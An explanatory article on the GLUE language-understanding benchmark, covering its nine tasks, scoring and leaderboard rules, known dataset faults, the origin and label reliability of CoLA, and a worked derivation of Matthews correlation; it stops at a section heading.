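# The GLUE benchmark: Matthews correlation on CoLA, accuracy on SST-2, and the limits of the average score

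## What GLUE contains and how a system is scored on it

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark that researchers use to compare computer systems that process written English. It consists of a fixed set of test questions with known answers, divided into nine tasks. In each task, the system reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a label or a number, for instance to indicate whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. A public website scores the answers and ranks systems by their average over the nine tasks.

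### What "general" meant to the people who built it

Six researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in 2018. Most language systems of the time handled one task each and did badly on text unlike their training data, whereas people move easily between tasks and kinds of text. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) therefore called for a single model that could learn many linguistic tasks in different domains and get beyond "the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". They did not define understanding apart from the tasks, so a system that does well on all nine tasks counts as more general than one that does well on two.

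GLUE accepts any system that can take one sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction, whatever its internal design. SentEval, a similar earlier collection, tested only systems that convert each sentence separately into a list of numbers, which excluded methods that compare two sentences word by word. Many of SentEval's tasks were also closely related to sentiment analysis, and systems had nearly solved some of the others.

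The GLUE team used existing datasets for all nine tasks because, in their view, the field had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. But the datasets were designed for different purposes, and each had its own mix of labels and customary measure.

The datasets also differ in size, from 634 training examples to about 393,000. Wang and colleagues wanted this range, and they expected the small tasks to eventually make training nine separate models from scratch uncompetitive. A model that starts from nothing will learn little from 634 examples, so a competitive system needs knowledge from the other tasks or from pretraining, which is earlier training on large amounts of ordinary text.

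Results from the following year support the GLUE team's reasoning. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) took BERT, a pretrained language model that Google had released in 2018, and trained it on all the GLUE tasks together. The resulting model, MT-DNN, scored 81.4 on RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples, against BERT's 70.1. On MNLI, a task of the same kind with 393,000 examples, both models scored 86.7 on text from the same sources as the training data. The benefit of training on the tasks together almost disappeared when a task had plenty of its own data. BERT had already done well with a separate copy fine-tuned for each task (trained further on that task's labelled examples), so pretraining alone already supplied much of the outside knowledge that the GLUE team had in mind.

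### The nine tasks

Only two of the nine tasks take a single sentence as input. In CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, the system judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, meaning that native speakers would consider it well-formed. The sentences come from books and articles on linguistics. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the GLUE data, gives this example, labeled "acceptable": "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." With "won't buys" in place of "won't buy", the right label would be "unacceptable". In SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the system classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. "The plot never finds its feet" would count as negative.

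Three tasks concern similarity and paraphrase:

- MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, has pairs of sentences from online news, and the system decides whether the two are equivalent in meaning. "The firm cut 300 jobs on Monday" and "On Monday the company laid off 300 people" would be equivalent.
- QQP, the Quora Question Pairs, poses the same problem for questions that users typed into the website Quora. "How do I learn to swim?" matches "What is the best way to learn swimming?" but not "How do I teach my son to swim?"
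- STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, asks for a number. People rated each pair for similarity, on a scale that Wang and colleagues give as 1 to 5, and the system tries to predict the rating. "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing an instrument" would sit towards the top without reaching it.

The remaining four tasks are forms of natural language inference. The system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis follows from it.

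- MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference Corpus, has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. In one training item the premise lists product and geography as the two basic dimensions of cream skimming, and the hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." The label is neutral, since a list of dimensions leaves open what makes the practice work. The premises come from ten kinds of source, among them fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. One half of the test set matches the genres of the training data and the other half does not.
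- RTE, for Recognizing Textual Entailment, merges the data of four annual competitions and has two labels, entailment and not entailment. "The mayor of Oslo resigned on Friday after a vote" entails "Oslo's mayor resigned".
- QNLI pairs a question with one sentence from a Wikipedia paragraph, and the system decides whether the sentence contains the answer. For "When did the bridge open?" the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" does, and "The bridge cost four million pounds to open" does not. The GLUE team made these pairs out of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. To stop systems from simply counting shared words, they chose cases where the sentence most similar to the question was the wrong one, and an equal number where the right sentence was the most similar but a wrong one came a close second.
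- WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of hand-written puzzles about pronouns. Take "The jug would not go in the cupboard because it was too tall." The GLUE team replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn. "The jug was too tall" follows from the original sentence, and "The cupboard was too tall" does not.

The label codes are worth checking because they vary by task. In Hugging Face's copy, 0 means "entailment" in QNLI and RTE but "not entailment" in WNLI.

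The training sizes, test sizes and measures below are those that Wang and colleagues published. The development sizes are Hugging Face's counts.

| Group | Task | Training | Development | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Single sentence | CoLA | 8.5k | 1,043 | 1k | Matthews correlation |
| | SST-2 | 67k | 872 | 1.8k | accuracy |
| Similarity and paraphrase | MRPC | 3.7k | 408 | 1.7k | accuracy and F1 |
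| | STS-B | 7k | 1,500 | 1.4k | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| | QQP | 364k | 40,430 | 391k | accuracy and F1 |
| Inference | MNLI | 393k | 19,647 | 20k | accuracy, matched and mismatched |
| | QNLI | 105k | 5,463 | 5.4k | accuracy |
| | RTE | 2.5k | 277 | 3k | accuracy |
| | WNLI | 634 | 71 | 146 | accuracy |

The GLUE team's published figure of 7k training pairs for STS-B looks wrong. Hugging Face counts 5,749. Training and development pairs together come to 7,249, so the team probably included the development pairs.

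For STS-B, whose answers are numerical ratings, Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between predicted and true ratings is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders agree.

### How a system gets its score

Each task has three sets of examples. The system learns from the training set. Its builders use the development set, which also has labels, to choose between versions of the system, and they use the test set for the final score. Wang and colleagues trained each of their own first models three times, kept the run with the best average on the development sets, and scored that run on the test sets. If they had chosen the run by its test score, the published score would have included any luck that run had on the test sentences.

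GLUE's organisers withhold the test labels. Hugging Face's sample MNLI test items, for instance, have −1 in place of the label. A participant runs the system on the test sentences of all nine tasks and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which compares them with the stored labels and shows a score for each task along with the average. Because participants upload only predictions, the organisers cannot check how they were produced.

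Four of GLUE's nine tasks use test labels that had never been published. The GLUE team received the labels for CoLA, MNLI and QQP privately from the datasets' creators. The WNLI test set uses new examples, drawn from fiction books, that the Winograd puzzles' creators supplied. The test labels for the other five tasks, including SST-2, had already been public in some form, so their secrecy is not guaranteed.

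The site also limits each user to two submissions a day. Every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Someone could change a single WNLI prediction, upload again and learn that label from whether accuracy went up or down. At one label per upload, extracting all 146 labels in the WNLI test set would take 73 days under the limit and an afternoon without it. A more ordinary danger, which involves no cheating, is that a team uploads dozens of variants and reports the best, so it selects its model on the test set instead of the development set.

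Because of the limit, Wang and colleagues also published development scores as a reference for later work, and Liu and colleagues used development scores to compare variants of their model. Published GLUE scores may therefore come from either the development set or the test set, and the two are not interchangeable. One of the GLUE team's first systems scored 44.1 on CoLA's development set and 35.0 on its test set. Some of that drop is expected when researchers choose a run by its development score. But the sets can also differ in kind, as Nangia and Bowman (2019) noted in *Human vs. Muppet*, so they used test examples to measure how well people do on GLUE. Their annotators had labelled at most 500 examples per task, so Nangia and Bowman could not submit the answers through the website and sent them to the organisers privately.

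### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a system judges ten sentence pairs in the style of MRPC. Seven of the pairs are truly equivalent and three are not.

| | System answers "equivalent" | System answers "not equivalent" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly equivalent | 6 true positives | 1 false negative | 7 |
| Truly not equivalent | 2 false positives | 1 true negative | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

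This is a confusion matrix. "Equivalent" is the positive class here, by convention. Prevalence is the share of test examples that truly belong to the positive class, so it is 7/10. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct:

accuracy = (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.70

F1 combines two other fractions. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of true positives that the system finds, 6/7 or about 0.86. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower of the two. In terms of the table:

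F1 = 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 2 + 1) = 0.80

This formula does not include true negatives, so thousands more of them would not change a system's F1 if the other counts stayed the same.

A majority-class classifier gives every input the most common label, so it labels all ten pairs "equivalent". Its accuracy is 7/10, the same as the system's, but its F1 is higher, at 14/17, or 0.82. The system still correctly identified one of the three pairs that differ in meaning, which a classifier that always answers "equivalent" can never do.

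F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If "not equivalent" is the positive class, the same ten predictions give the system an F1 of 0.40 and the majority-class classifier an F1 of zero.

Wang and colleagues report F1 next to accuracy for MRPC and QQP because the classes in both are unbalanced. F1 penalizes a classifier that always picks the majority class in QQP, but not in MRPC. In MRPC, 68% of pairs are positive, so if the test set has the same share, answering "equivalent" every time earns an F1 of about 81. The simplest network that the GLUE team trained on MRPC alone scored slightly lower, with an F1 of 79.4 and an accuracy of 69.3. In QQP, 63% of pairs are negative, so always picking the majority class earns an F1 of zero.

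Readers can confuse the two scores for these tasks when comparing published tables, because Wang and colleagues print accuracy before F1, while Liu and colleagues print F1 first in their test results.

### Two faults in the converted datasets

QNLI and WNLI both began as something other than sentence-pair tasks, and in both the conversion caused trouble.

The first release of QNLI allowed a shortcut. GLUE defines the task as a yes-or-no judgement on one question and one sentence, but Liu and colleagues' system compared the candidate sentences for each question and ranked the most likely answer first. Ranking is easier because the system only has to find the best candidate, not decide whether each one is good enough. On the development set, a BERT-based model trained to rank reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for BERT judging each pair separately. Liu and colleagues took the gap to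 show how much the formulation of a problem matters.

Much of MT-DNN's lead over BERT was an artefact of the data. The first version of the dataset expired on 30 January 2019, and its replacement has slightly fewer training pairs, 105,000 against the 108,000 listed in Wang and colleagues' workshop paper. On the new version, MT-DNN fell from 97.4% to 92.9% while BERT rose from 90.5% to 92.4%, which cut MT-DNN's lead from about seven points to half a point. The new pairs were evidently no harder for a system that judged them one at a time, and MT-DNN's score fell because it could no longer benefit from the shortcut.

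The easier ranking approach to QNLI may have survived the update that the GLUE team said removed it. *FreeLB*, a September 2019 paper on a training method, describes the approach as still in use. It reports searching the data for pairs with the same question, then labelling the higher-scoring candidate "entailment" and the other "not entailment", and counts this among the tricks that a high QNLI score required. Two QNLI scores from 2019 may therefore not be comparable, because the systems may have solved different problems.

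The fault in WNLI is that some hypotheses occur in both the training and the development set, with opposite labels. A model that memorises its training examples will therefore get the matching development examples wrong. The opposite labels arise because Winograd puzzles have versions that differ by a single word or phrase, which changes the answer. In the sentence about the jug, replacing "tall" with "shallow" makes "it" refer to the cupboard. The hypothesis in that puzzle also changes, from "The jug was too tall" to "The jug was too shallow", but many puzzles change only the premise, so the same hypothesis is true in one version and false in the other.

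The effect is large enough that one of the GLUE team's first systems got only seven of the 71 examples in the WNLI development set right (9.9%), where random guessing would get about half. Such a set is misleading for choosing between versions of a system, because the version that has learned its training data best may score the lowest.

The test set's examples are new, and 65% of them are labeled "not entailment", so a classifier that always gives that answer scores 65.1%. None of the GLUE team's models beat this, so the team replaced their predictions with the constant answer. A WNLI score of exactly 65.1 in an early results table usually comes from that constant answer. According to Nangia and Bowman, no system on the leaderboard had done better by May 2019.

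Many researchers responded by dropping the task. *ConvBERT* (2020), a paper on a modified version of BERT, excludes WNLI because of how it was constructed, and cites BERT and OpenAI's GPT as precedents. Nangia and Bowman objected to this practice because they found that people scored 95.9% on the WNLI test examples, which shows that the questions have clear answers. They blamed the failures on the tiny training set and on the care the puzzle writers took to avoid statistical cues. They seem to be right about the test set, and the defect in the development set does not excuse a poor test score, though it does make a good one harder to reach. *FreeLB* describes a workaround, which was to train on Winograd data from outside GLUE and use a version of the test set that marks the relevant words in each sentence. The marking restores some of the information lost in the conversion.

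### The default measure and its exceptions

Wang and colleagues state that, unless they say otherwise, a task has balanced classes and is scored by accuracy. This applies to SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE, but not to STS-B, which has no classes. WNLI is also scored by accuracy, even though its test set is unbalanced. For MRPC and QQP, the team reports F1 as well as accuracy, citing common practice.

CoLA is the only one of the nine tasks that uses Matthews correlation. The GLUE team took the measure from the CoLA paper and described it as suited to unbalanced binary classification, with a range from −1 to 1 and a score of 0 for uninformed guessing.

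## CoLA: where the sentences and the labels come from

CoLA's creators scored it by Matthews correlation because it has more than twice as many acceptable sentences as unacceptable ones. This imbalance comes from the source of the data. Every sentence in CoLA is an example that a linguist published to make a point about English grammar, and the label is usually that linguist's own judgment.

### Acceptability judgments in linguistics

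Native speakers can tell, without studying grammar, that "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is good English and that "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. Linguists in the generative tradition, which began with Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, use these judgments as their main evidence. For Chomsky, an adequate grammar of a language produces all the strings of words its speakers find acceptable, and no others. A linguist who proposes a rule therefore prints sentences the rule allows beside sentences it forbids, and marks the forbidden ones with an asterisk.

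Linguists distinguish a sentence's acceptability, which speakers report, from its grammaticality, which depends on whether a particular theory of the grammar allows it. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) draw this distinction in a footnote to *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, the paper that introduced CoLA, although their abstract describes the sentences as "grammatical or ungrammatical". They wanted to know whether neural networks learn the grammatical concepts that linguists consider central, since a network can do well on many practical language tasks without them.

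Neither notion is the same as frequency. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" should have "is" instead of "are", but English speakers often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a correct sentence that hardly anyone will ever need to say, about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

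### Choosing and editing the examples

Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 sentences from 23 works published between 1967 and 2013. Half come from six syntax textbooks. One of these, by Kim and Sells, is the largest single source and contributed 1,965 sentences. The next largest sources are Levin's reference work on the behaviour of thousands of English verbs (1,459) and Ross's 1967 dissertation on the places in a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of (1,029).

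Earlier researchers often made bad sentences by deleting words from real ones or by machine-translating them into another language and back. Published examples are already labeled. They also tend to be short and to differ from a good sentence in one identifiable way, so a system cannot reject them just because they look jumbled.

The team kept every usable acceptable example but was choosier about the unacceptable ones. The examples below are from the CoLA paper.

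| Kind of fault | Example | In CoLA? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | Maryann should leaving. | yes | "Should" needs the form "leave" |
| Syntactic | What did Bill buy potatoes and _? | yes | The question word comes from inside a phrase joined by "and" |
| Semantic | Kim persuaded it to rain. | yes | "Persuade" needs an object with a mind |
| Pragmatic oddity | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | no | Falls do not take an hour |
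| Unavailable meaning | He loves John. | no | "He" cannot mean John |
| Prescriptive rule | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | no | A schoolbook rule forbids it |
| Nonce word | This train is arrivable. | no | "Arrivable" is not a word |

The example of Bill's fall tests knowledge of the world more than knowledge of English, because someone who has never seen a ladder could not tell what is odd about it. "He loves John" is a good sentence about two men, and the words alone don't show that the linguist meant one man. Nonce words were left out because many systems in 2018 had a fixed list of words and could not process new ones. That limit matters less for BERT and its successors, which break unfamiliar words into pieces.

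CoLA's definition of acceptability excludes prescriptive rules, because speakers learn these rules from teachers and do not need them to speak the language. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) includes them for Quebec French. Its 25,153 main sentences and their labels come from an online guide by the Office québécois de la langue française, the province's language authority. Many of the errors are borrowings from English, such as "rencontrer les besoins" for "meet the needs" instead of "répondre aux besoins". A sentence with the first phrase is labeled 0 even if speakers use it every day. QFrCoLA has the same format as CoLA, but it measures knowledge of an official norm.

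Warstadt and colleagues also edited some of the sentences. They allowed only the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, so they changed "That new handle unscrews easily" to "That new handle detaches easily", whose verb behaves the same way. They completed fragments, for example by adding "has a red cover" to "The Bill's book". Where a linguist had bracketed an optional phrase, as in "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast", they made one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one.

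Fewer than 3% of the examples were marked as somewhere between good and bad. The team dropped those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "*?" as unacceptable.

CoLA's sentences vary in how hard they are to judge. A random sample in the paper includes "They can sing", which is easy. It also includes "The men would have been all working", which comes from a 1982 article and is labeled acceptable, and "Usually, any lion is majestic", which is labeled unacceptable.

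### Training, development and test sentences

Seventeen of CoLA's 23 source publications supply all of the training set and part of the development and test sets. The other six, which the paper calls out-of-domain, appear only in the development and test sets.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 in-domain publications | 8,551 | 527 | 530 |
| 6 out-of-domain publications | 0 | 516 | 533 |
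| Total | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 |

These figures add up to 10,657. The paper's list of sources gives an in-domain subtotal of 9,515, which is 93 too low. One source has exactly 93 sentences, so the team probably left it out of the sum.

A system that has memorised its training sentences will do badly on both parts of the test, while one that has adapted to the style and common topics of the 17 training publications may do well on the in-domain part and worse on the out-of-domain part. To see how much this depends on the choice of publications, Warstadt and colleagues drew five other sets of held-out publications at random and retrained their classifier for each. It did worse on the unfamiliar publications in four cases and slightly better in the fifth. The gap is therefore usually real, but its size depends on which publications are held out.

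In GLUE, Wang and colleagues combine the two parts of the CoLA test set and report one score, which does not show in which part the errors fell. Half of the test sentences come from publications that the system has not trained on, which makes the test harder than a random split would be.

Because the test labels are private, researchers who work outside the GLUE website sometimes test on the 516 out-of-domain development sentences, as Beauchemin and Khoury do. A "CoLA test" result in a paper can therefore be based on half as many sentences as a GLUE result, all of them from the six unfamiliar publications.

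*Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) allows more detailed error analysis by annotating all 1,043 development sentences for 13 major and 59 minor grammatical features. The average minor feature occurs in only 71 sentences, so scores for individual constructions are rough. More than 40% of the development sentences involve unusual arrangements of a verb's arguments, such as passives, partly because Levin's book is about such arrangements. Warstadt and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a balanced set would look like, since linguists have no agreed list of key constructions.

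### Why 70% of the sentences are acceptable

Overall, 70.5% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, with little difference between the training set and the two development sets. The share varies considerably by source publication, from 57.1% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in an introductory textbook. Textbooks have to show how a construction works before showing how it can go wrong, while researchers looking for a construction's limits print more unacceptable examples. In Ross's dissertation, only 61.8% of the examples are acceptable. The pattern is loose, with about 74% acceptable across the six textbooks and about 67% across the other sources. The team also raised the overall share slightly by excluding only unacceptable sentences.

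The 30% figure doesn't measure how often people speak ungrammatically. Warstadt and colleagues took their examples from the linguistics literature because native speakers seldom produce unacceptable sentences like "Maryann should leaving".

Corpora in other languages show that the share of acceptable sentences depends closely on the source. Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, applied CoLA's method to Italian linguistics texts, and 84.5% of the resulting sentences are acceptable. Among the sentences from one textbook, the share is 97.7%. Jentoft and Samuel (2023), in *NoCoLA*, used Norwegian sentences from exam essays by foreign learners. They made one unacceptable sentence for each error a corrector had marked, so a learner's sentence with three errors produces three unacceptable sentences and one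 acceptable one. Only 31.5% of NoCoLA's sentences are acceptable.

In the French data, 69.5% of the sentences from the Quebec guide are acceptable. The guide's articles illustrate correct usage more often than mistakes. Beauchemin and Khoury took a second set from a column by the Académie française, which prints what to say next to what not to say, and 53.9% of those sentences are acceptable.

A program that always answers "acceptable" would therefore be right on 84% of the Italian sentences and 32% of the Norwegian ones.

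### How far people agree with the labels

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, judge 200 sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, half from each development set. On average, a student agreed with 86.1% of the labels, with a Matthews correlation of 0.697. The majority vote of the five agreed with 87% (0.713). A system that always matched the majority vote would therefore be marked wrong on about one CoLA sentence in eight.

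The paper is slightly inconsistent about this. Its results table gives the majority vote 87% on the in-domain half and 91% on the other half, which would make 89% overall. The share of disputed labels is therefore 11% or 13%, a difference of only about four of the 200 sentences.

The team extracted the examples from PDF files, and character recognition sometimes garbles a sentence or loses its asterisk. They estimate that this affects 1–2% of the corpus. They attribute the other eleven points of disagreement to missing context and to differences between the author's dialect and the student's, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The students agreed with their own majority vote 93% of the time, more often than they agreed with the labels. That figure is somewhat inflated because each student's vote counts towards the majority, but it suggests that the students would have rejected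 many of the disputed labels together.

A less charitable explanation is that linguists judge their own examples and may hear what their theory predicts. In 2010, Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko called on theoretical linguists to measure the reliability of their judgments. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, did this for Adger's *Core Syntax*, a textbook that later supplied 948 of CoLA's sentences. They tested all 469 of its data points on US English with 440 people who had no stake in the results, and at least 98% held up.

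The 98% and the 87% are compatible because a statistical test over hundreds of people can confirm a linguist's claim even if a fair number of them disagree, whereas CoLA needs the right answer for each sentence. Warstadt and colleagues, following a reviewer, also point out that some of the related studies asked people which of two sentences was better, which is arguably an easier question. Adger's book may also be more reliable than the average CoLA source. Sprouse and Almeida's result makes it unlikely that linguists are inventing their data, but it does not show that every label in the corpus is correct.

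Some labels are certainly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a paper about reading the internal states of language models, found some by accident when its classifiers kept rejecting sentences labeled "acceptable", including "He will can go", "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". The paper then had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences. Their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them.

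That is about twice the students' rate, and some of the excess comes from the models' errors. They also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is grammatical, with the verb phrase moved to the front for emphasis. Because the 25% includes errors in the vote as well as errors in CoLA, the students' 13% remains the better estimate, despite the small sample.

The Japanese counterpart seems to have noisier labels. *JCoLA* (2023) reports that a majority of native speakers agreed with 79.5% of the published judgments in a sample of 200 in-domain sentences. For the out-of-domain part, the team collected judgments on all 1,751 sentences and deleted the 380 on which the majority disagreed with the linguist, so the majority agrees with every remaining label. This removes mistakes, but also sentences on which speakers and linguists really differ. For a Turkish version,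 *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a similar filter, in which four people judged each sentence and the team kept it only if at least three agreed.

Another solution is to insert known types of errors into good sentences, so that no judges are needed. *DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 small programs to introduce mistakes common among Danish speakers, such as confusing the verbs for "lie" and "lay". Every sentence appears once intact and once with an error, so the classes are exactly balanced. *ltzGLUE* (2026) does much the same with sentences from a Luxembourgish dictionary, and its errors include misspellings.

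This method can produce damaged sentences that are still acceptable. Barmina and colleagues restricted their programs to cases where an expert thought this unlikely, and then checked the output. Cruder methods also do fairly well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues inserted, deleted or shuffled words at random, and a language model classified about 94% of the results as ungrammatical. The labels may be cleaner than CoLA's, but the errors are less interesting because people can usually spot them without a theory of syntax.

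### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

CoLA labels each sentence as either acceptable or unacceptable, but speakers' judgments are a matter of degree. In 2014, Lau, Clark and Lappin ran English sentences through machine translation, which introduced errors of varying severity, and asked many speakers to judge the results. Some speakers answered yes or no, and others used one of two graded scales. The average judgments from the three methods were highly correlated. In a longer 2016 paper, Lau and colleagues concluded that acceptability judgments are "gradient in nature", and that this is a problem for any theory that classes every sentence as either in the language or out of it.

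Warstadt and colleagues reply that yes-or-no labels are good enough for published examples because linguists design these to be clear cases. Few examples in the sources carry question marks, which partly supports this view. But the question marks show only how often the linguists recorded doubt, and the students disagreed with the labels at least four times as often.

The 2014 result also suggests that the yes-or-no format is not the main problem. If enough people answer yes or no, the share who say yes is a graded score. CoLA has only one verdict per sentence, so it has no such score. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) avoids this limitation by using sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that native speakers had rated individually on a seven-point scale.

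*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) treats acceptability as a matter of degree but explicitly leaves open whether grammaticality is too. Acceptability could be graded even if every sentence is either grammatical or not, because other factors may also affect people's judgments. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) lists some candidates, including how plausible a sentence is and how easy it is to picture.

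This raises the question of whether CoLA's labels record grammaticality or acceptability. In *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take the view that a linguist's label reflects grammaticality and that ordinary speakers judge acceptability better. Their Chinese corpus, CoLAC, has labels from both, and they treat the speakers' labels as correct. The two can disagree completely. All six speakers who rated a sentence meaning "Zhangsan's face is a bit red" found it unacceptable, although a linguist had printed it as grammatical.

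Asking ordinary speakers does not remove the disagreement. CoLAC's labels come from speakers' mean ratings on a four-point scale. The average participant's verdicts had a Matthews correlation of 0.65 with those labels, slightly lower than the 0.70 between the students and CoLA. Hu and colleagues mention dialect as one of the causes. An example in CoLA is "I don't remember what all I said?", which the three language models also rejected. "What all" is normal in parts of the United States and strange elsewhere. One label cannot be right for both groups, and CoLA does not record where the author or the students came from.

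CoLA presents each sentence alone, but a sentence that seems unacceptable by itself may make sense after the right question. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes experiments in which people rated sentences alone, in a relevant text and in an irrelevant one. The ratings were closer together when the sentences appeared in either text. The lack of context may therefore account for some of the sharp division between CoLA's two classes.

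The last choice was to judge sentences one at a time. The alternative is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, of which only one is acceptable. BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 such pairs in English, appeared in 2020. Pairs suit language models because a model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the probabilities of the two sentences can be compared. Length and rare words can lower a good sentence's probability as much as a mistake can, but they affect both sentences in a pair about equally, which makes the comparison fair. Wang, Qiu and colleagues note that these probabilities work well for comparing sentences within a pair but do not sharply separate good sentences from bad ones overall.

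Warstadt and colleagues knew of the method but decided against it because linguists still mostly publish verdicts on single sentences, and the leading theories predict whether a sentence is grammatical, not whether it is better than another. As a result, a system has to decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In GLUE, it usually learns this from the 8,551 training labels, including any mistaken ones.

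## How Matthews correlation is computed and why it suits CoLA

A program that labels every CoLA sentence "acceptable" is right about 70% of the time, so a system can reach that accuracy without any ability to judge English grammar. Matthews correlation (MCC) gives such a program a score of zero because it measures how closely the predicted labels vary with the true ones.

### From Pearson's correlation to four counts

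MCC is the Pearson correlation between two lists that contain only zeros and ones. Pearson correlation, which GLUE also uses for the similarity ratings in STS-B, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average of the products of paired entries minus the product of the two averages.

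Write 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". One list holds the linguists' labels and the other holds the system's answers. The average of the first list is the prevalence, π = (TP + FN) / N, where N is the number of sentences. The average of the second is the prediction rate, q = (TP + FP) / N, which is the share of sentences that the system labels "acceptable". The product of two paired entries is 1 for a true positive and 0 otherwise, so the average product is TP / N. This gives

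covariance = TP/N − πq = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / N²

The second form follows from writing out π and q in terms of the four counts and cancelling. A list of zeros and ones with average π has a standard deviation of √[π(1 − π)], and the other list has one of √[q(1 − q)]. Dividing by both removes N:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The four brackets are the row and column totals of the confusion matrix.

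The covariance is the share of sentences that are true positives minus πq, the share expected if the answers had nothing to do with the labels. Dividing by the standard deviations puts the result on a scale from −1, where every answer is wrong, to 1, where every answer is right.

Swapping the positive and negative classes exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves the formula unchanged. Unlike F1, MCC therefore does not depend on which class counts as positive.

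### An example with 1,000 sentences

Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, 700 of them acceptable. One classifier labels every sentence acceptable. Another correctly labels 560 of the 700 acceptable sentences and 180 of the 300 unacceptable ones.

| | Always "acceptable" | Second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| True positives | 700 | 560 |
| False negatives | 0 | 140 |
| True negatives | 0 | 180 |
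| False positives | 300 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| MCC | undefined, set to 0 | 0.39 |

The second classifier accepts 680 sentences, so q is 0.68. By chance, we would expect 0.70 × 0.68 × 1,000 = 476 true positives. It has 560, an excess of 84 in 1,000 sentences, so the covariance is 0.084. The standard deviations are 0.458 and 0.466, so the Matthews correlation is 0.084 / (0.458 × 0.466) = 0.39.

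F1 is slightly higher for the useless classifier. F1 doesn't count true negatives, so the 180 bad sentences that the second classifier caught raise its score only by reducing its false positives. That gain is too small to offset the 140 good sentences it missed. Accuracy correctly ranks the second classifier higher, but by only four points.

MCC can be negative even when half the answers are right. The documentation for *matthews_corrcoef*, the MCC function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with three positive items and one negative. The predictions label two of the positive items correctly, but they label the third as negative and the only negative item as positive. Accuracy is therefore 0.50, while MCC is −0.33.

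### When every answer is the same

The formula gives 0/0 for a classifier that labels every sentence "acceptable". Its predictions do not vary, so their standard deviation is zero and their correlation with the true labels is undefined.

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) justifies setting the value to 0 with a limit. It replaces the two empty cells of the confusion matrix with a small number ε and lets ε approach 0. In the example, the numerator becomes 700ε − 300ε, or 400ε, and the denominator becomes √[1,000 × (700 + ε) × (300 + ε) × 2ε]. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio goes to 0. At ε = 1 it is already 0.02. The limit is still 0 if the two cells shrink at different rates.

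The scikit-learn function follows this convention by returning 0 whenever the denominator is 0, and Hugging Face uses that function for its own version of the measure.

Sources agree less about how to score test sets that contain only one class. Chicco and Jurman would give a system 1 if it labels every example in such a set correctly and −1 if it gets every one wrong, while scikit-learn returns 0 in both cases. In the public scikit-learn issue *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024), a user argued that a result of this kind should have been 1.

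If every sentence in a set is acceptable, even a flawless system gets an MCC of 0. This does not affect the CoLA score in GLUE, since the test set has both classes, but it can affect error analysis. Warstadt and colleagues computed MCC separately for sentences with particular constructions, such as questions or pronouns. Their groups were broad, but a researcher who uses finer ones may end up with only a handful of sentences, all of them acceptable.

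### From smallpox tables to protein structure

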